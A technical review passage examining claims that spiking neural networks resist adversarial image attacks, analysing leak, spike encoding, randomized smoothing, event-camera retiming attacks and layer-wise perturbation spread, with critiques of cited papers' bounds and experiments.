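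The leak also has little effect in short runs. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a common setting, a repeated perturbation reaches $7.7\,\delta$ after eight steps, compared with $8\,\delta$ without a leak.

### From leak to sparse firing to robustness

Sharmin and colleagues measured what leak does to a whole network, and they offered a formula to explain the result. For a constant input $I$, they solve the geometric series for the number of steps $n$ that the potential needs to reach the threshold. With $r = V_{th}/I$, the spike rate is

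$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{\ln \lambda}{\ln\left[\,r\lambda - (r-1)\,\right]}$$

For an input of one fifth of the threshold, the firing rate is 0.196 at $\lambda = 0.99$, 0.178 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.152 at $\lambda = 0.9$. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the input falls within the neuron's silent zone, so the neuron never fires.

They then trained a small convolutional network, VGG5, on CIFAR-10 with different leak factors. For black-box attacks, they computed FGSM and PGD images with a budget of 8/255 on a conventional VGG5 and tested the spiking networks on them. As $\lambda$ fell to 0.95, robust accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points, while clean accuracy varied by about 2 points. They say more leak means fewer spikes, which they describe as "sparsity and hence, robustness".

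The formula confirms that leak makes a neuron fire less often, but not that this makes it less sensitive to a change in input. In this example, it becomes more sensitive. For the same input of one fifth of the threshold, a 1 percent increase in input raises the spike rate by 1.03 percent at $\lambda = 0.99$, by 1.16 percent at $\lambda = 0.95$ and by 1.44 percent at $\lambda = 0.9$. Even the absolute change in rate grows slightly as the leak increases. Leak protects the neurons it silences, but the closer it brings a neuron that still fires to the silent zone, the more steeply that neuron's rate depends on the input.

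It's also doubtful that leakier networks fire less after training. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks*, Chowdhury, Lee and Roy (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three amounts of leak and found average spiking activity of 9.45 percent with the most leak, 5.26 percent with less and 4.94 percent with none. The order was the same on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They argue that a leaky network with few spikes would have too little activity in its deeper layers to learn anything, so training raises the weighted inputs until enough neurons fire. The leakier networks also held up better against noise even though they fired more, so sparse firing can't have been the reason.

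Sharmin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They consider the formula applicable because all their networks started from the same converted network and ended up with similar weights. That is reasonable, although they plot spike rates calculated from the formula rather than the rates of the trained networks. Their argument also adds no support for the inference from sparsity to robustness.

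Another possible explanation for the 3 to 6 points is that the attack images, which came from a ReLU network, transferred less well to spiking networks with more leak. An integrate-and-fire neuron without leak closely approximates a ReLU, and adding leak makes the spiking network less like the one the attack was designed on. A white-box attack at each leak setting would have helped to separate the two explanations.

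### Leak as a filter for fast noise

Chowdhury and colleagues explain the benefit of leak differently, arguing that it filters out fast fluctuations. They calculated how much of each input frequency survives in the output spikes of a single neuron driven by random noise. A neuron without leak passes all frequencies, while a leaky neuron weakens the high ones. The neuron without leak adds up its input, which smooths out fluctuations, but its spikes are the differences between successive rounded totals, and taking differences undoes the smoothing.

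Networks with and without leak were trained on clean images under rate encoding, then tested with Gaussian or impulse noise at eight levels of severity, with fresh noise drawn at every time step. The networks without leak lost far more accuracy at high severity than the leaky ones, although all started from almost the same clean accuracy of about 90 percent on CIFAR-10. Training failed when the leak was too strong.

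Filtering by the leak is probably not the whole explanation, because the networks also differ in their weights. One measurement from the same study also fits this explanation only partly. It is the frequency below which 70 percent of the power in the correct output neuron's signal lies. On clean images, this frequency was lowest in the leakiest network, as expected if the leak acts as a filter. But noise raised it by 0.043 on a normalised scale in that network, and by only 0.005 in the network without leak. If the leak had simply removed the fast noise, the leakiest network's output should have changed least.

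The result doesn't carry over to the standard attack, which repeats the same perturbation at every time step. Chowdhury and colleagues say that slow noise passes through leaky and non-leaky neurons alike, and a constant perturbation is the slowest noise possible. *MPD-SGR* (2025) still cites both leak experiments when it lists the leak factor among the structural parameters that affect robustness.

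### A stability result for the membrane

Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, start from the same difference between a clean and an attacked run and turn it into a training method. Their networks use a hard reset, and for a neuron with incoming weights $w_j$ the full equation is

$$d(t) = \lambda\, d(t-1) + \sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j(t) - \lambda R(t-1)$$

Here $\Delta s_j(t)$ is 1 if the attack removed a spike from neuron $j$ at that step, $-1$ if it added one, and 0 if it did neither. $R(t-1)$ is the difference between the potentials that the two runs lost in their resets one step earlier. $R$ is zero until the first spike, after which it makes $d$ fluctuate sharply, as they illustrate with constant inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 times the threshold. They drop $R$ for all time steps and call what remains the membrane potential perturbation dynamics.

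The simplified equation therefore describes a neuron that never resets. If both runs spike together, the true difference vanishes but the simplified one remains. If only one run spikes, the true difference jumps by roughly a whole threshold, and the simplified one doesn't include this jump. It does measure well, on a continuous scale, how strongly the perturbation pushes the neuron. Ding and colleagues compare it with two measures based on the spikes themselves, which change in discrete steps and therefore give training a coarser signal.

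For the simplified equation they state a stability theorem. Let $\|d\|$ and $\|\Delta s\|$ be the square roots of the summed squares over all neurons and time steps, and let $\|W\|$ be the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. Then, according to the theorem,

$$\|d\| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}\;\|W\|\,\|\Delta s\|$$

This bound is too small. For one neuron with a weight of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, an attack that removes one incoming spike at each of three steps changes the potential by 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so $\|d\|$ is 2.51 and $\|\Delta s\|$ is 1.73. The ratio is 1.45, but the theorem allows at most 1.41. The proof loses a factor when it squares a sum, and the correct constant is $1/(1-\lambda)$ without the square root. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the value in all the paper's experiments, the correct constant is 100 instead of 10. The printed bound still holds over the eight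 time steps used there, because the ratio cannot exceed 7.7 in that time.

The corrected theorem still shows that the simplified dynamics are stable, so a bounded disturbance shifts the membrane potential by a bounded amount. But a shift can flip a spike if it exceeds the gap between the potential and the firing threshold. The bound doesn't include the threshold, so the theorem doesn't rule out flipped spikes.

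The idea works better as a training method. Ding and colleagues penalize the squared simplified difference in the last spiking layer and let training adjust the leak at each time step. They tested VGG11, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Combined with adversarial training, the penalty raised robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 29.1 to 37.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.2 percent. Robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points in a wider and deeper network.

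Most of this has little to do with the leak. The adjustable leak factors barely changed from their starting values. With the penalty switched on, VGG5 scored 27.3 percent with adjustable leak and 26.8 percent with ordinary leak. Without adversarial training, VGG11 correctly classified only 0.01 percent of images attacked with ten steps of PGD with ordinary leak and 0.02 percent with adjustable leak, so the membrane by itself gave almost no protection against this attack.

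### Trained leak factors

In *FEEL-SNN*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) train a separate leak factor for every neuron at every time step, and combine this with an input encoding that blurs the image more at later steps. In their theoretical analysis, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at step $t$ contains the product of all leak factors from step $t$ to the end of the run. Smaller factors therefore shrink the gradient, which should make the loss rise less when the input changes slightly.

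The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack solves an optimisation problem to find a small change that causes an error, rather than increasing the loss within a fixed per-pixel budget as PGD does. A VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 ($T = 4$, budget 4/255, four PGD steps) had the following accuracies, in percent, with the leak factor fixed at different values:

| Leak factor | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
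| $\lambda = 1$ (no leak) | 92.3 | 39.7 | 21.6 | 10.1 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 92.5 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 11.0 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 90.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 | 11.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 89.3 | 52.2 | 38.0 | 12.4 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (no memory) | 81.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 12.5 |
| Learned | 92.7 | 44.3 | 30.3 | 12.4 |

Xu and colleagues read the PGD column as confirmation that a smaller leak factor makes the network more robust, but the table could also mean that PGD becomes less effective at finding harmful changes. Between no leak and no memory, PGD accuracy triples but CW accuracy rises by only 2.3 points, so small harmful changes to the images evidently still exist. At $\lambda = 0$, the network also does slightly better against four steps of PGD than against the single step of FGSM, although PGD is normally a much stronger attack. When more steps make an attack weaker, the likeliest reason is that the gradients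 provide poor directions for the attack.

A smaller gradient could mean that the loss is flatter around the image, or only that the surrogate gradient has become less informative. The theory doesn't determine which explanation is correct.

Unlike setting $\lambda$ to zero, learning the leak factors avoids the loss of clean accuracy. How much robustness the learned factors add depends heavily on the test. Without the special encoding, they raised accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 15.6 to 27.7 percent at a budget of 4/255. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps, they raised it from 0.16 to 1.3 percent. Adding them to adversarial training in that harder test raised accuracy from 8.6 to 11.2 percent. A trained leak may therefore be a modest supplement to adversarial training, but it is a poor substitute for it.

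### Why leak makes timing matter

Leak also makes a neuron's output depend on when its input spikes arrive, which can help an attacker. Suppose a neuron has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $V_{th} = 1$, and receives two spikes, each with a weight of 0.6. If they arrive together, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If they arrive one step apart, the contribution of the first decays to 0.3 before the second arrives, so the potential reaches only 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. Without leak, the potential would reach 1.2 in either case.

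Two such spikes that arrive $k$ steps apart bring the potential to $0.6(1+\lambda^k)$, so the neuron fires only if $\lambda^k$ is at least 2/3. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the spikes can be up to 40 steps apart, with $\lambda = 0.9$ up to three, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ they have to coincide. *Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes leak as a way for a neuron to filter signals by arrival time. The paper adds that in continuous time, any change to a leaky neuron's weights, however small, alters its response to some spike train. A clocked network, which works in discrete steps, is less sensitive to such changes because fewer spike trains are possible.

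The leak weakens a pulse in the same way whether it is stray noise or the first half of a meaningful coincidence. A leaky neuron is deterministic, so any randomness in its response to a given image comes from the rate encoding, and direct encoding adds none. Sharmin and colleagues nevertheless regard the response as non-deterministic, and for that reason count its dependence on timing as a second source of robustness.

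Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that precise spike timing improves robustness. That may hold for attacks that change pixel brightness, where the attacker controls spike times only indirectly. If the attacker can move the spikes themselves, they can directly target the timing that the network relies on.

### Moving spikes in event-camera data

Event cameras give the attacker that kind of access because the input already consists of timed events. Software usually sorts the events into a grid of time bins before they reach the network. A binary grid records only whether a pixel produced an event in a given bin, and an integer grid records how many. Most earlier attacks on such data add or delete events, which leaves a trace because the number of events changes. SpikeFool (2022), for example, adapts a sparse image attack by rounding its changes to whole spikes.

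*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that only moves existing events in time. Each event keeps its pixel and its polarity (whether the pixel became brighter or darker), and no two events with the same pixel and polarity may land in the same time bin. The total number of events at each pixel therefore stays the same, so the attack would not affect a network that only added up events over the whole recording. The paper uses three alternative limits on the attacker: the number of bins each event may move, the sum of all the moves, or the number of events moved.

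Finding the best moves is a discrete problem, so ordinary PGD doesn't apply. The attack stores a probability for every permitted move of every event. At each iteration, it picks a specific rearrangement within the budget, runs the network on it, and improves the probabilities using the gradient with respect to them. When Yu and colleagues instead ran the network on the average over all moves, one of the attack's success rates fell from 98.5 to 84.3 percent.

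The results below are for VGGSNN, a convolutional spiking network, with ten time bins. The dataset, DVS-Gesture, contains event-camera recordings of eleven hand and arm gestures. The attack success rate covers only recordings the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Attacker's budget | Success rate, binary grid (%) | Success rate, integer grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every event may move by 1 bin | 96.4 | 65.9 |
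| Every event may move by up to 3 bins | 100 | 85.0 |
| Moves add up to at most 8,000 bins | 98.5 | 55.0 |
| At most 1,000 events move | 55.8 | 21.6 |
| At most 2,000 events move | 87.2 | 40.7 |
| At most 4,000 events move | 98.9 | 67.4 |

On the binary grid, 4,000 events are 2.45 percent of the total. The other two networks tested on binary DVS-Gesture were about as vulnerable when that many events were moved, with attack success rates of 98.5 and 99.2 percent. On N-MNIST, an event-camera version of a handwritten-digit collection, moving 400 events, or 14.2 percent of the total, defeated all three networks at least 98.5 percent of the time. At equal numbers of altered events, the attack is competitive with SpikeFool and with a 2025 attack that flips entries of the binary grid, and it is often stronger on DVS-Gesture and N-MNIST.

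Yu and colleagues present these changes as plausible sensor noise, since real event cameras have timing jitter and delays. That description seems too generous for the first two budgets, because with ten bins the attacker may shift every event by a tenth of the recording. The budgets that limit the number of moved events are more worrying, because almost all events keep their original timing. Many of the moved events belong to the background rather than the moving arm.

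Finer bins make the attack harder on the binary grid. With a limit of 4,000 moved events, the success rate fell from 98.9 percent at 10 bins to 48.0 at 20, 23.0 at 30 and 13.3 at 40. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of occupied bins, so the attacker must move more events for the same effect. On the integer grid, with a limit of 8,000, the rate fell only from 95.9 to 81.7 percent.

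The gap between the two grids fits how a threshold responds to abrupt changes. Moving a lone event on a binary grid switches one entry off and another on, whereas moving one of several events on an integer grid changes a count slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that binary inputs also leave more potentials close to the threshold. They don't compare leaky networks with non-leaky ones, so we can't tell from their results how much of the vulnerability comes from leak. Letting the network learn its leak didn't protect it, however, and in one integer-grid test it raised the attack's success rate from 79.1 to 92.9 percent.

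Other defences did not do much better. Simple filters that smooth the events or suppress rapid repeats lowered clean accuracy by tens of percentage points before they had much effect on the attack. Adversarial training on retimed events reduced the binary-grid network's clean accuracy from 95 percent to between 23 and 48 percent, depending on the training budget. Its robust accuracy stayed at or below 10 percent under the budget used in training.

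The integer-grid network benefited more. Training with the 8,000-bin budget raised its robust accuracy against that budget by roughly 12 points, to 54.5 percent, but lowered its clean accuracy by 26 points. The undefended network had a 55.0 percent attack success rate, corresponding to a robust accuracy of about 43 percent.

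## How converting an image into spikes affects robustness

Sharmin and colleagues based their 2020 robustness claim on a comparison in which the conventional network received pixel values and the spiking networks received spikes generated randomly from those values. Because both the input and the neurons differed, either could account for a difference in robustness. Later studies could separate the two effects because spiking networks can also take unchanged pixel values as input, a method called direct encoding.

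### The noise in Poisson encoding

Poisson encoding treats a pixel's brightness $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a probability. At each time step the encoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends a spike if the number is below $p$. The measured rate, meaning the share of the $T$ steps that contain a spike, equals $p$ on average but varies from run to run, with variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

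The noise is largest for a mid-grey pixel and disappears for a pure black or white one. Its standard deviation, in brightness levels out of 255, compares with the usual attack budget of 8 levels as follows:

| Time steps $T$ | Noise, mid-grey pixel ($p = 0.5$) | Noise, dark or bright pixel ($p = 0.1$ or $0.9$) | Gap between possible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| 50 | 18 | 11 | 5.1 |
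| 150 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 7 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

For a mid-grey pixel, the noise is eight times the attacker's budget at $T = 4$ steps, about twice the budget at $T = 50$, equal to it at roughly $T = 250$, and about a third of it at $T = 2{,}000$.

With few steps, the noise hides the perturbation in a single pixel, but a neuron adds up many pixels, and the noise partly cancels in the sum while an aligned attack does not. Take the earlier neuron with 27 inputs and equal weights, and suppose all its pixels are mid-grey. At $T = 4$, the shift that the attacker can cause in the neuron's average input is about two-thirds of the noise. At $T = 50$, it is 2.3 times the noise. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs, the shift is four times the noise even at $T = 4$.

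Random spikes work like dithering, in that a small change to a pixel always shifts its average spike rate. A pixel of 0.50 spikes in 50 percent of steps on average and a pixel of 0.53 in 53 percent, however few steps there are. This contradicts Sharmin and colleagues, who attribute the encoder's effect to rounding that discards small changes.

### Fewer time steps

Sharmin and colleagues tested the encoder by training VGG5 networks on CIFAR-10 with 50, 75, 100 or 150 time steps and attacking them with black-box FGSM. They rounded the pixels to 4 bits (16 brightness levels) before encoding. Cutting the number of steps from 150 to 50 raised robust accuracy by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy only from 88.9 to 87.5 percent. In converted networks, which ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, the number of steps made almost no difference.

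They attribute the gain to coarser input at low $T$, and the lack of a gain in converted networks to averaging over many steps. Noise seems the better explanation. As $T$ falls from 150 to 50 steps, the noise in a mid-grey pixel grows from 10 levels to 18. The gap between possible rates grows only from 1.7 levels to 5.1, and the 4-bit rounding has already spaced the pixel values 17 levels apart, so the encoder can hardly make the image much coarser. In the converted networks, the noise is at most 7 levels, which is below the attack budget throughout.

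Coarser rounding, from 4 bits to 2, raised the converted networks' robust accuracy from about 21 to about 28 percent. But any network can use rounding as a preprocessing step, and the converted networks were about as robust as a conventional network with the same rounding. With 2 bits the levels are 85 apart, so if brightness is evenly spread, a change of 8 moves only about 9 percent of pixels to another level, and each of those jumps by 85. An attacker who knows about the rounding can concentrate on those pixels. Sharmin and colleagues list input quantisation among the earlier defences, and later attacks defeated most of these.

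### The same network with and without noise

*Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared rate and direct encoding on otherwise identical spiking networks with 10 time steps. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the rate-encoded networks kept up to about 20 percentage points more accuracy than the directly encoded ones. Direct encoding gave better clean accuracy, especially with few time steps.

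Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RSC-SNN*, added a conventional network to the comparison, and also a spiking network that received Gaussian noise instead of random spikes. All their spiking networks used neurons without leak. These are the results for VGG5 on CIFAR-10, in percent, under white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps:

| Network and input | Noise variance per pixel | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
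|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, unchanged pixels | 0 | 90.95 | 10.89 | 0.12 |
| Spiking, direct encoding | 0 | 90.69 | 6.19 | 0.03 |
| Spiking, Poisson encoding, 16 steps | at most 0.016 | 83.18 | 31.20 | 22.16 |
| Spiking, Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 80.29 | 51.29 | 37.28 |
| Spiking, stronger Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 78.67 | 66.61 | 58.94 |

Replacing ReLU neurons with spiking ones did not improve robust accuracy here. Robust accuracy rose only when the input contained noise. As the amount of noise increased, robust accuracy kept rising and clean accuracy fell.

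Wu and colleagues drew the Gaussian noise once per image and repeated it at every time step. They also tried fresh noise at each step, which improved robustness much less and reduced clean accuracy less. This fits the sampling formula, since averaging fresh noise over eight steps reduces its variance from 0.1 to about 0.013.

The gain is smaller on larger images. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Poisson encoding raised accuracy under PGD from 0 to 4.7 percent in a residual network (one with shortcuts between layers). It also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 64.4 to 52.3 percent.

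Part of these gains comes from the noise disrupting the attack itself. Kim and colleagues credit the encoder's lack of a usable derivative. When Wu and colleagues averaged the attacker's gradient over many noise draws, the 37.28 percent in the table fell to 28.72 percent.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also support a mathematical guarantee, which no attack can later overturn. The technique, randomized smoothing, comes from work on conventional networks. It takes a classifier $f$, runs it on many noisy copies $z$ of an image $x$ and averages the outputs:

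$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{noise}(x)}\,[f(z)]$$

The averaged classifier $g$ can't change its answer abruptly, because two slightly different images produce almost the same mix of noisy copies.

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that a rate-encoded network already adds noise of this kind. In the simplest case, a single time step, brightening one pixel by $\delta$ only raises that pixel's probability of spiking by $\delta$. The probability that $g$ gives to a class is a weighted mean of its average over runs in which the pixel spikes and its average over runs in which it doesn't. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so shifting a weight of $\delta$ from one to the other changes the class probability by at most $\delta$. If the attacker changes many pixels, the class probability changes by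 at most the sum of the absolute pixel changes, $\|\delta\|_1$.

For $T$ steps they prove a weaker version. If the most likely class has probability $p_a$ and the runner-up $p_b$, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a - p_b}{2\,T\,3^{T-1}}$$

At $T = 4$ the denominator is 216, so even a network that is completely certain of its answer is guaranteed to keep it only if the total change to the image is at most 1.2 brightness levels. This is enough to cover a change of one level to one colour value of one pixel. The standard attack budget allows each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8 levels, for a total of 24,576.

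The factor $3^{T-1}$ is unnecessary. The single-step argument applies to each of a pixel's $T$ spikes separately, and each contributes at most $\delta$, so the class probability changes by at most $T\delta$. With $T$ in place of $T\,3^{T-1}$, the guarantee at $T = 4$ becomes 27 times larger and covers a total change of up to 32 levels, which is still less than 1/700 of the standard budget. Mukhoty and colleagues say that a tighter bound may be possible.

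In practice, the average can't be computed exactly, so it is estimated from 100 noisy runs per image, with a 1 percent chance of error allowed. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 37.0 percent of test images against a total change of one level. An image passes only if all 100 runs agree on the correct class. With the tighter bound, the same images would be safe against a total change of about 28 levels.

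The noise lowers clean accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10 with four time steps, the direct-encoded network reached 92.2 percent and the rate-encoded one 79.6 percent, or 83.2 percent with a vote across ten runs. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 72.0, 50.9 and 55.3 percent.

Doubling the number of steps $T$ from four to eight recovered about 4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in single runs, while accuracy under PGD fell from 37.4 to 32.5 percent. Mukhoty and colleagues see this as confirmation of their theory, in which the robustness guarantee shrinks as $T$ grows. The drop is consistent with the theory, but a smaller guarantee doesn't imply that the network is less robust, since it may be robust to perturbations well beyond those the guarantee covers.

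Spiking networks can also be certified without noise. In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted certified training, which calculates how far an attack could move each neuron's activity and carries these limits through the network. They had to change the methods used for conventional networks because spiking neurons behave differently and take their input in a different form.

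### Would the same noise protect a conventional network?

The smoothing guarantee would also apply to a conventional network. The proof uses the random input and the bounds of 0 and 1 on class probabilities, but nothing about thresholds, leak or membrane potentials. Mukhoty and colleagues say that it holds for any base classifier. The guarantee therefore comes from Poisson encoding and is not evidence that spiking neurons are robust.

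Neither Sharmin and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues gave their conventional networks noisy input, so their results don't show how well a conventional network with this noise would resist actual attacks. A fair test would train a ReLU network on the same random spikes, either on their average over $T$ steps or on each step separately with the outputs averaged. If it were as robust as the spiking network, the encoder would account for the whole advantage.

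A network loses much of its accuracy under rate encoding if it wasn't trained with the noise. Mukhoty and colleagues also tested a spiking VGG-16 converted from a conventional network. With four time steps, it classified 92.6 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly under direct encoding but only 11.8 percent under rate encoding, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Even with 128 steps, it reached only 63.1 percent under rate encoding.

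Adding a little noise during training and removing it afterwards isn't enough either. Training a direct-encoded network with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels raised its accuracy under PGD only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

Spiking networks may still have a practical advantage with rate encoding, since random binary input suits their hardware. Kim and colleagues estimated that a rate-encoded VGG5 would use about 35 percent less energy than a direct-encoded one on a digital accelerator chip. The energy saving is a reason to choose rate encoding for a spiking network, but it doesn't indicate whether the neurons filter out attacks.

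### Adjusting the amount of noise

If noise improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, it may be useful to control how much noise the encoding adds. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs through Signed Rate Encoding*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) reduce the noise by subtracting the average brightness of the training images before encoding. Pixels darker than average become negative and produce spikes of $-1$, while brighter ones produce spikes of $+1$. The variance at each step is then $|x|(1-|x|)$, where $x$ is the centred value.

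If the average pixel value is 0.4, subtracting it turns a pixel of 0.5 into 0.1 and reduces the variance of its spikes from 0.25 to 0.09. But a black pixel, which had no noise before, becomes $-0.4$ and has a variance of 0.24. The total effect therefore depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, two independent encodings of the same picture differ in an average of 994 of 3,072 inputs per step with unsigned spikes, and 942 with signed spikes.

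Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $T = 4$ rose from 78.8 to 82.1 percent, while accuracy under PGD fell from 38.9 to 36.9 percent. This looks like the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Less noise probably isn't the only reason clean accuracy improved, because on CIFAR-100 it rose by 4.2 points even though the average number of differing inputs also rose slightly, from 953 to 964. Centring the data may also have helped, since it often makes training easier. Ordinary rate encoding doesn't allow centring because a probability can't be negative.

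The same paper introduces an attack that changes the spikes after encoding, so the random sampling can no longer dilute the perturbation. Changing at most 20 of the 3,072 input spikes per step reduced the ordinary rate-encoded network's accuracy to 28.7 percent, well below its accuracy under PGD on the pixels.

Adversarial training with this attack gives signed encoding suspiciously high accuracy on attacked images, which shouldn't count as robustness. On SVHN, the trained network classified 84.0 percent of clean images correctly and 92.3 percent of images with up to 10 altered spikes per step. An effective attack should not raise accuracy. The attack uses the correct label to choose which spikes to change, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the changes.

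*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with fully adjustable noise. The encoder divides the brightness scale into $N$ equal intervals and randomly rounds each pixel up or down to an interval boundary at every time step, with probabilities that make the average equal the pixel's original value. With $N = 4$, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.75 in 40 percent of steps and 0.5 in the rest. The standard deviation of the rounded value at one step is at most $1/(2N)$. Setting $N = 1$ gives Poisson encoding, and a very large $N$ gives direct encoding.

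In a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps, this encoding raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0 to 6.4 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 90.9 to 87.4 percent. It helped more when combined with adversarial training that also penalizes the network for amplifying changes, raising accuracy under the same attack from 13.2 to 24.1 percent.

These robust accuracies may be too high. Liu and colleagues also used APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and is usually stronger. For the adversarially trained network with direct encoding, accuracy was 17.3 percent after ten steps of APGD and 19.1 percent after ten steps of PGD. With random rounding, accuracy was higher under APGD (43.4 percent) than under PGD (30.2 percent), which suggests that the noise disrupted the stronger attack.

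### Direct encoding

Direct encoding removes the sampling noise entirely, so the attacker's exact pixel values reach the first layer. Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*, examined what remained of the robustness claim under these conditions. They trained spiking networks with direct encoding and 6 to 10 time steps, without any defence, and compared them with conventional networks of the same layout. The accuracies under PGD, in percent, were:

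| Network and dataset | White-box, conventional | White-box, spiking | Black-box, conventional | Black-box, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 6.2 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The three deeper spiking networks did worse than their conventional counterparts under both kinds of attack. Only the small VGG5 did better, by 22 points under white-box FGSM but 3 points under PGD, so most of its advantage disappeared when the attacker took more than one step.

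Kundu and colleagues also found that, with direct encoding, reducing the number of time steps $T$ for VGG11 on CIFAR-100 did not improve accuracy on attacked images, whereas it did in the rate-encoded networks of Sharmin and colleagues. This is expected if fewer steps help by adding sampling noise, because direct encoding has no sampling noise.

Sparse firing didn't make these networks robust either. They generally fired fewer spikes in total than rate-encoded networks, but more per time step, especially in the early layers. Kundu and colleagues suggest that sparsity might still correlate with robustness when measured per time step.

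They also checked whether LIF neurons shrink a perturbation, as Sharmin and colleagues had argued. In a single layer fed handwritten digits, leak reduced the difference between clean and attacked images only within a certain range of leak factors. They then gave a clean image and its attacked version to two VGG5 networks that differed only in their random starting point. The difference between the two spike patterns did not shrink consistently from one layer to the next in either network.

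## How a perturbation spreads from layer to layer

Sharmin and colleagues illustrate their claim that spiking neurons shrink a perturbation at every layer with a single image. They passed a clean 32-by-32-pixel image and its attacked version through ReLU neurons and through LIF neurons with $\lambda = 0.99$. They averaged the LIF neurons' spikes over all time steps to turn them back into an image. The perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, was 0.6 at the input and after the ReLU neurons, but 0.3 after the LIF neurons.

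A layer filters out a perturbation only if it shrinks the perturbation more than the picture. A neuron with no leak, a soft reset and a threshold of 2 turns a pixel of 0.60 into a spike rate of 0.30, and a pixel of 0.62 into a rate of 0.31. This halves both the picture and the perturbation, and the next layer can restore both by doubling its weights. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 0.5 has the same effect. A hard reset also shrinks the picture, because it discards any potential above the threshold when the neuron spikes. With a threshold of 1 and no leak, a picture whose pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 shrinks to about two-thirds of its norm. A perturbation that halved would then have shrunk by only about a quarter relative to the picture.

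A better measure is the relative distance that Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, use for conventional networks:

$$D = \frac{\|a - a'\|_2}{\|a\|_2}$$

Here $a$ is a layer's output for the clean image and $a'$ is its output for the attacked one. A layer filters the perturbation if $D$ is smaller after the layer than before it. Sharmin and colleagues report only the numerator of $D$.

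The demonstration also gives each pixel its own neuron, so it excludes the case where small changes to many inputs add up in one neuron, as they do in a trained network. HIRE-SNN later tested whole networks and found that perturbations did not consistently shrink from layer to layer.

Geng and Li (2023), in *HoSNNs*, measured relative errors in each layer of an ordinary LIF network and of one whose thresholds rise when a neuron's potential exceeds its average on clean training images. They trained both networks on weakly attacked CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the same black-box PGD images with a budget of 8/255. The network with adaptive thresholds had smaller errors and an accuracy of 76.6 percent, compared with 47.0 percent for the ordinary network. They also report that attacks can cause large deviations in the deep layers of ordinary LIF networks, which seems inconsistent with perturbations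 shrinking at every layer.

### One flipped spike, two layers later

When a small shift in a neuron's potential adds or removes a spike, the next neuron's weighted sum changes by a whole synaptic weight, however small the shift was. In the following example, the threshold is 1, and an attack raises the potential of neuron A in the first layer by 0.01 at one time step.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Potential, clean | Potential, attacked | Effect |
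|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 1 | from the pixels | 0.995 | 1.005 | gains a spike |
| B, layer 2 | 0.4 from A | 0.70 | 1.10 | gains a spike |
| C, layer 2 | −0.3 from A | 1.20 | 0.90 | loses its spike |
| D, layer 3 | 0.5 from B, −0.4 from C | 0.30 | 1.20 | gains a spike |

The shift of 0.01 has grown to 0.9. In a conventional network with the same weights and all neurons active, B would change by 0.004, C by −0.003 and D by 0.0032. But if A's potential had moved from 0.95 to 0.96, nothing in the later layers of the spiking network would have changed.

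Resets can undo part of the damage. With a hard reset, A starts again from zero in the attacked run. In the clean run it keeps most of its 0.995 and will probably spike one step later, so the flip may only have moved the spike one step earlier. That shift has little effect on a network that counts spikes over hundreds of steps, but a larger one if the network runs for only four steps.

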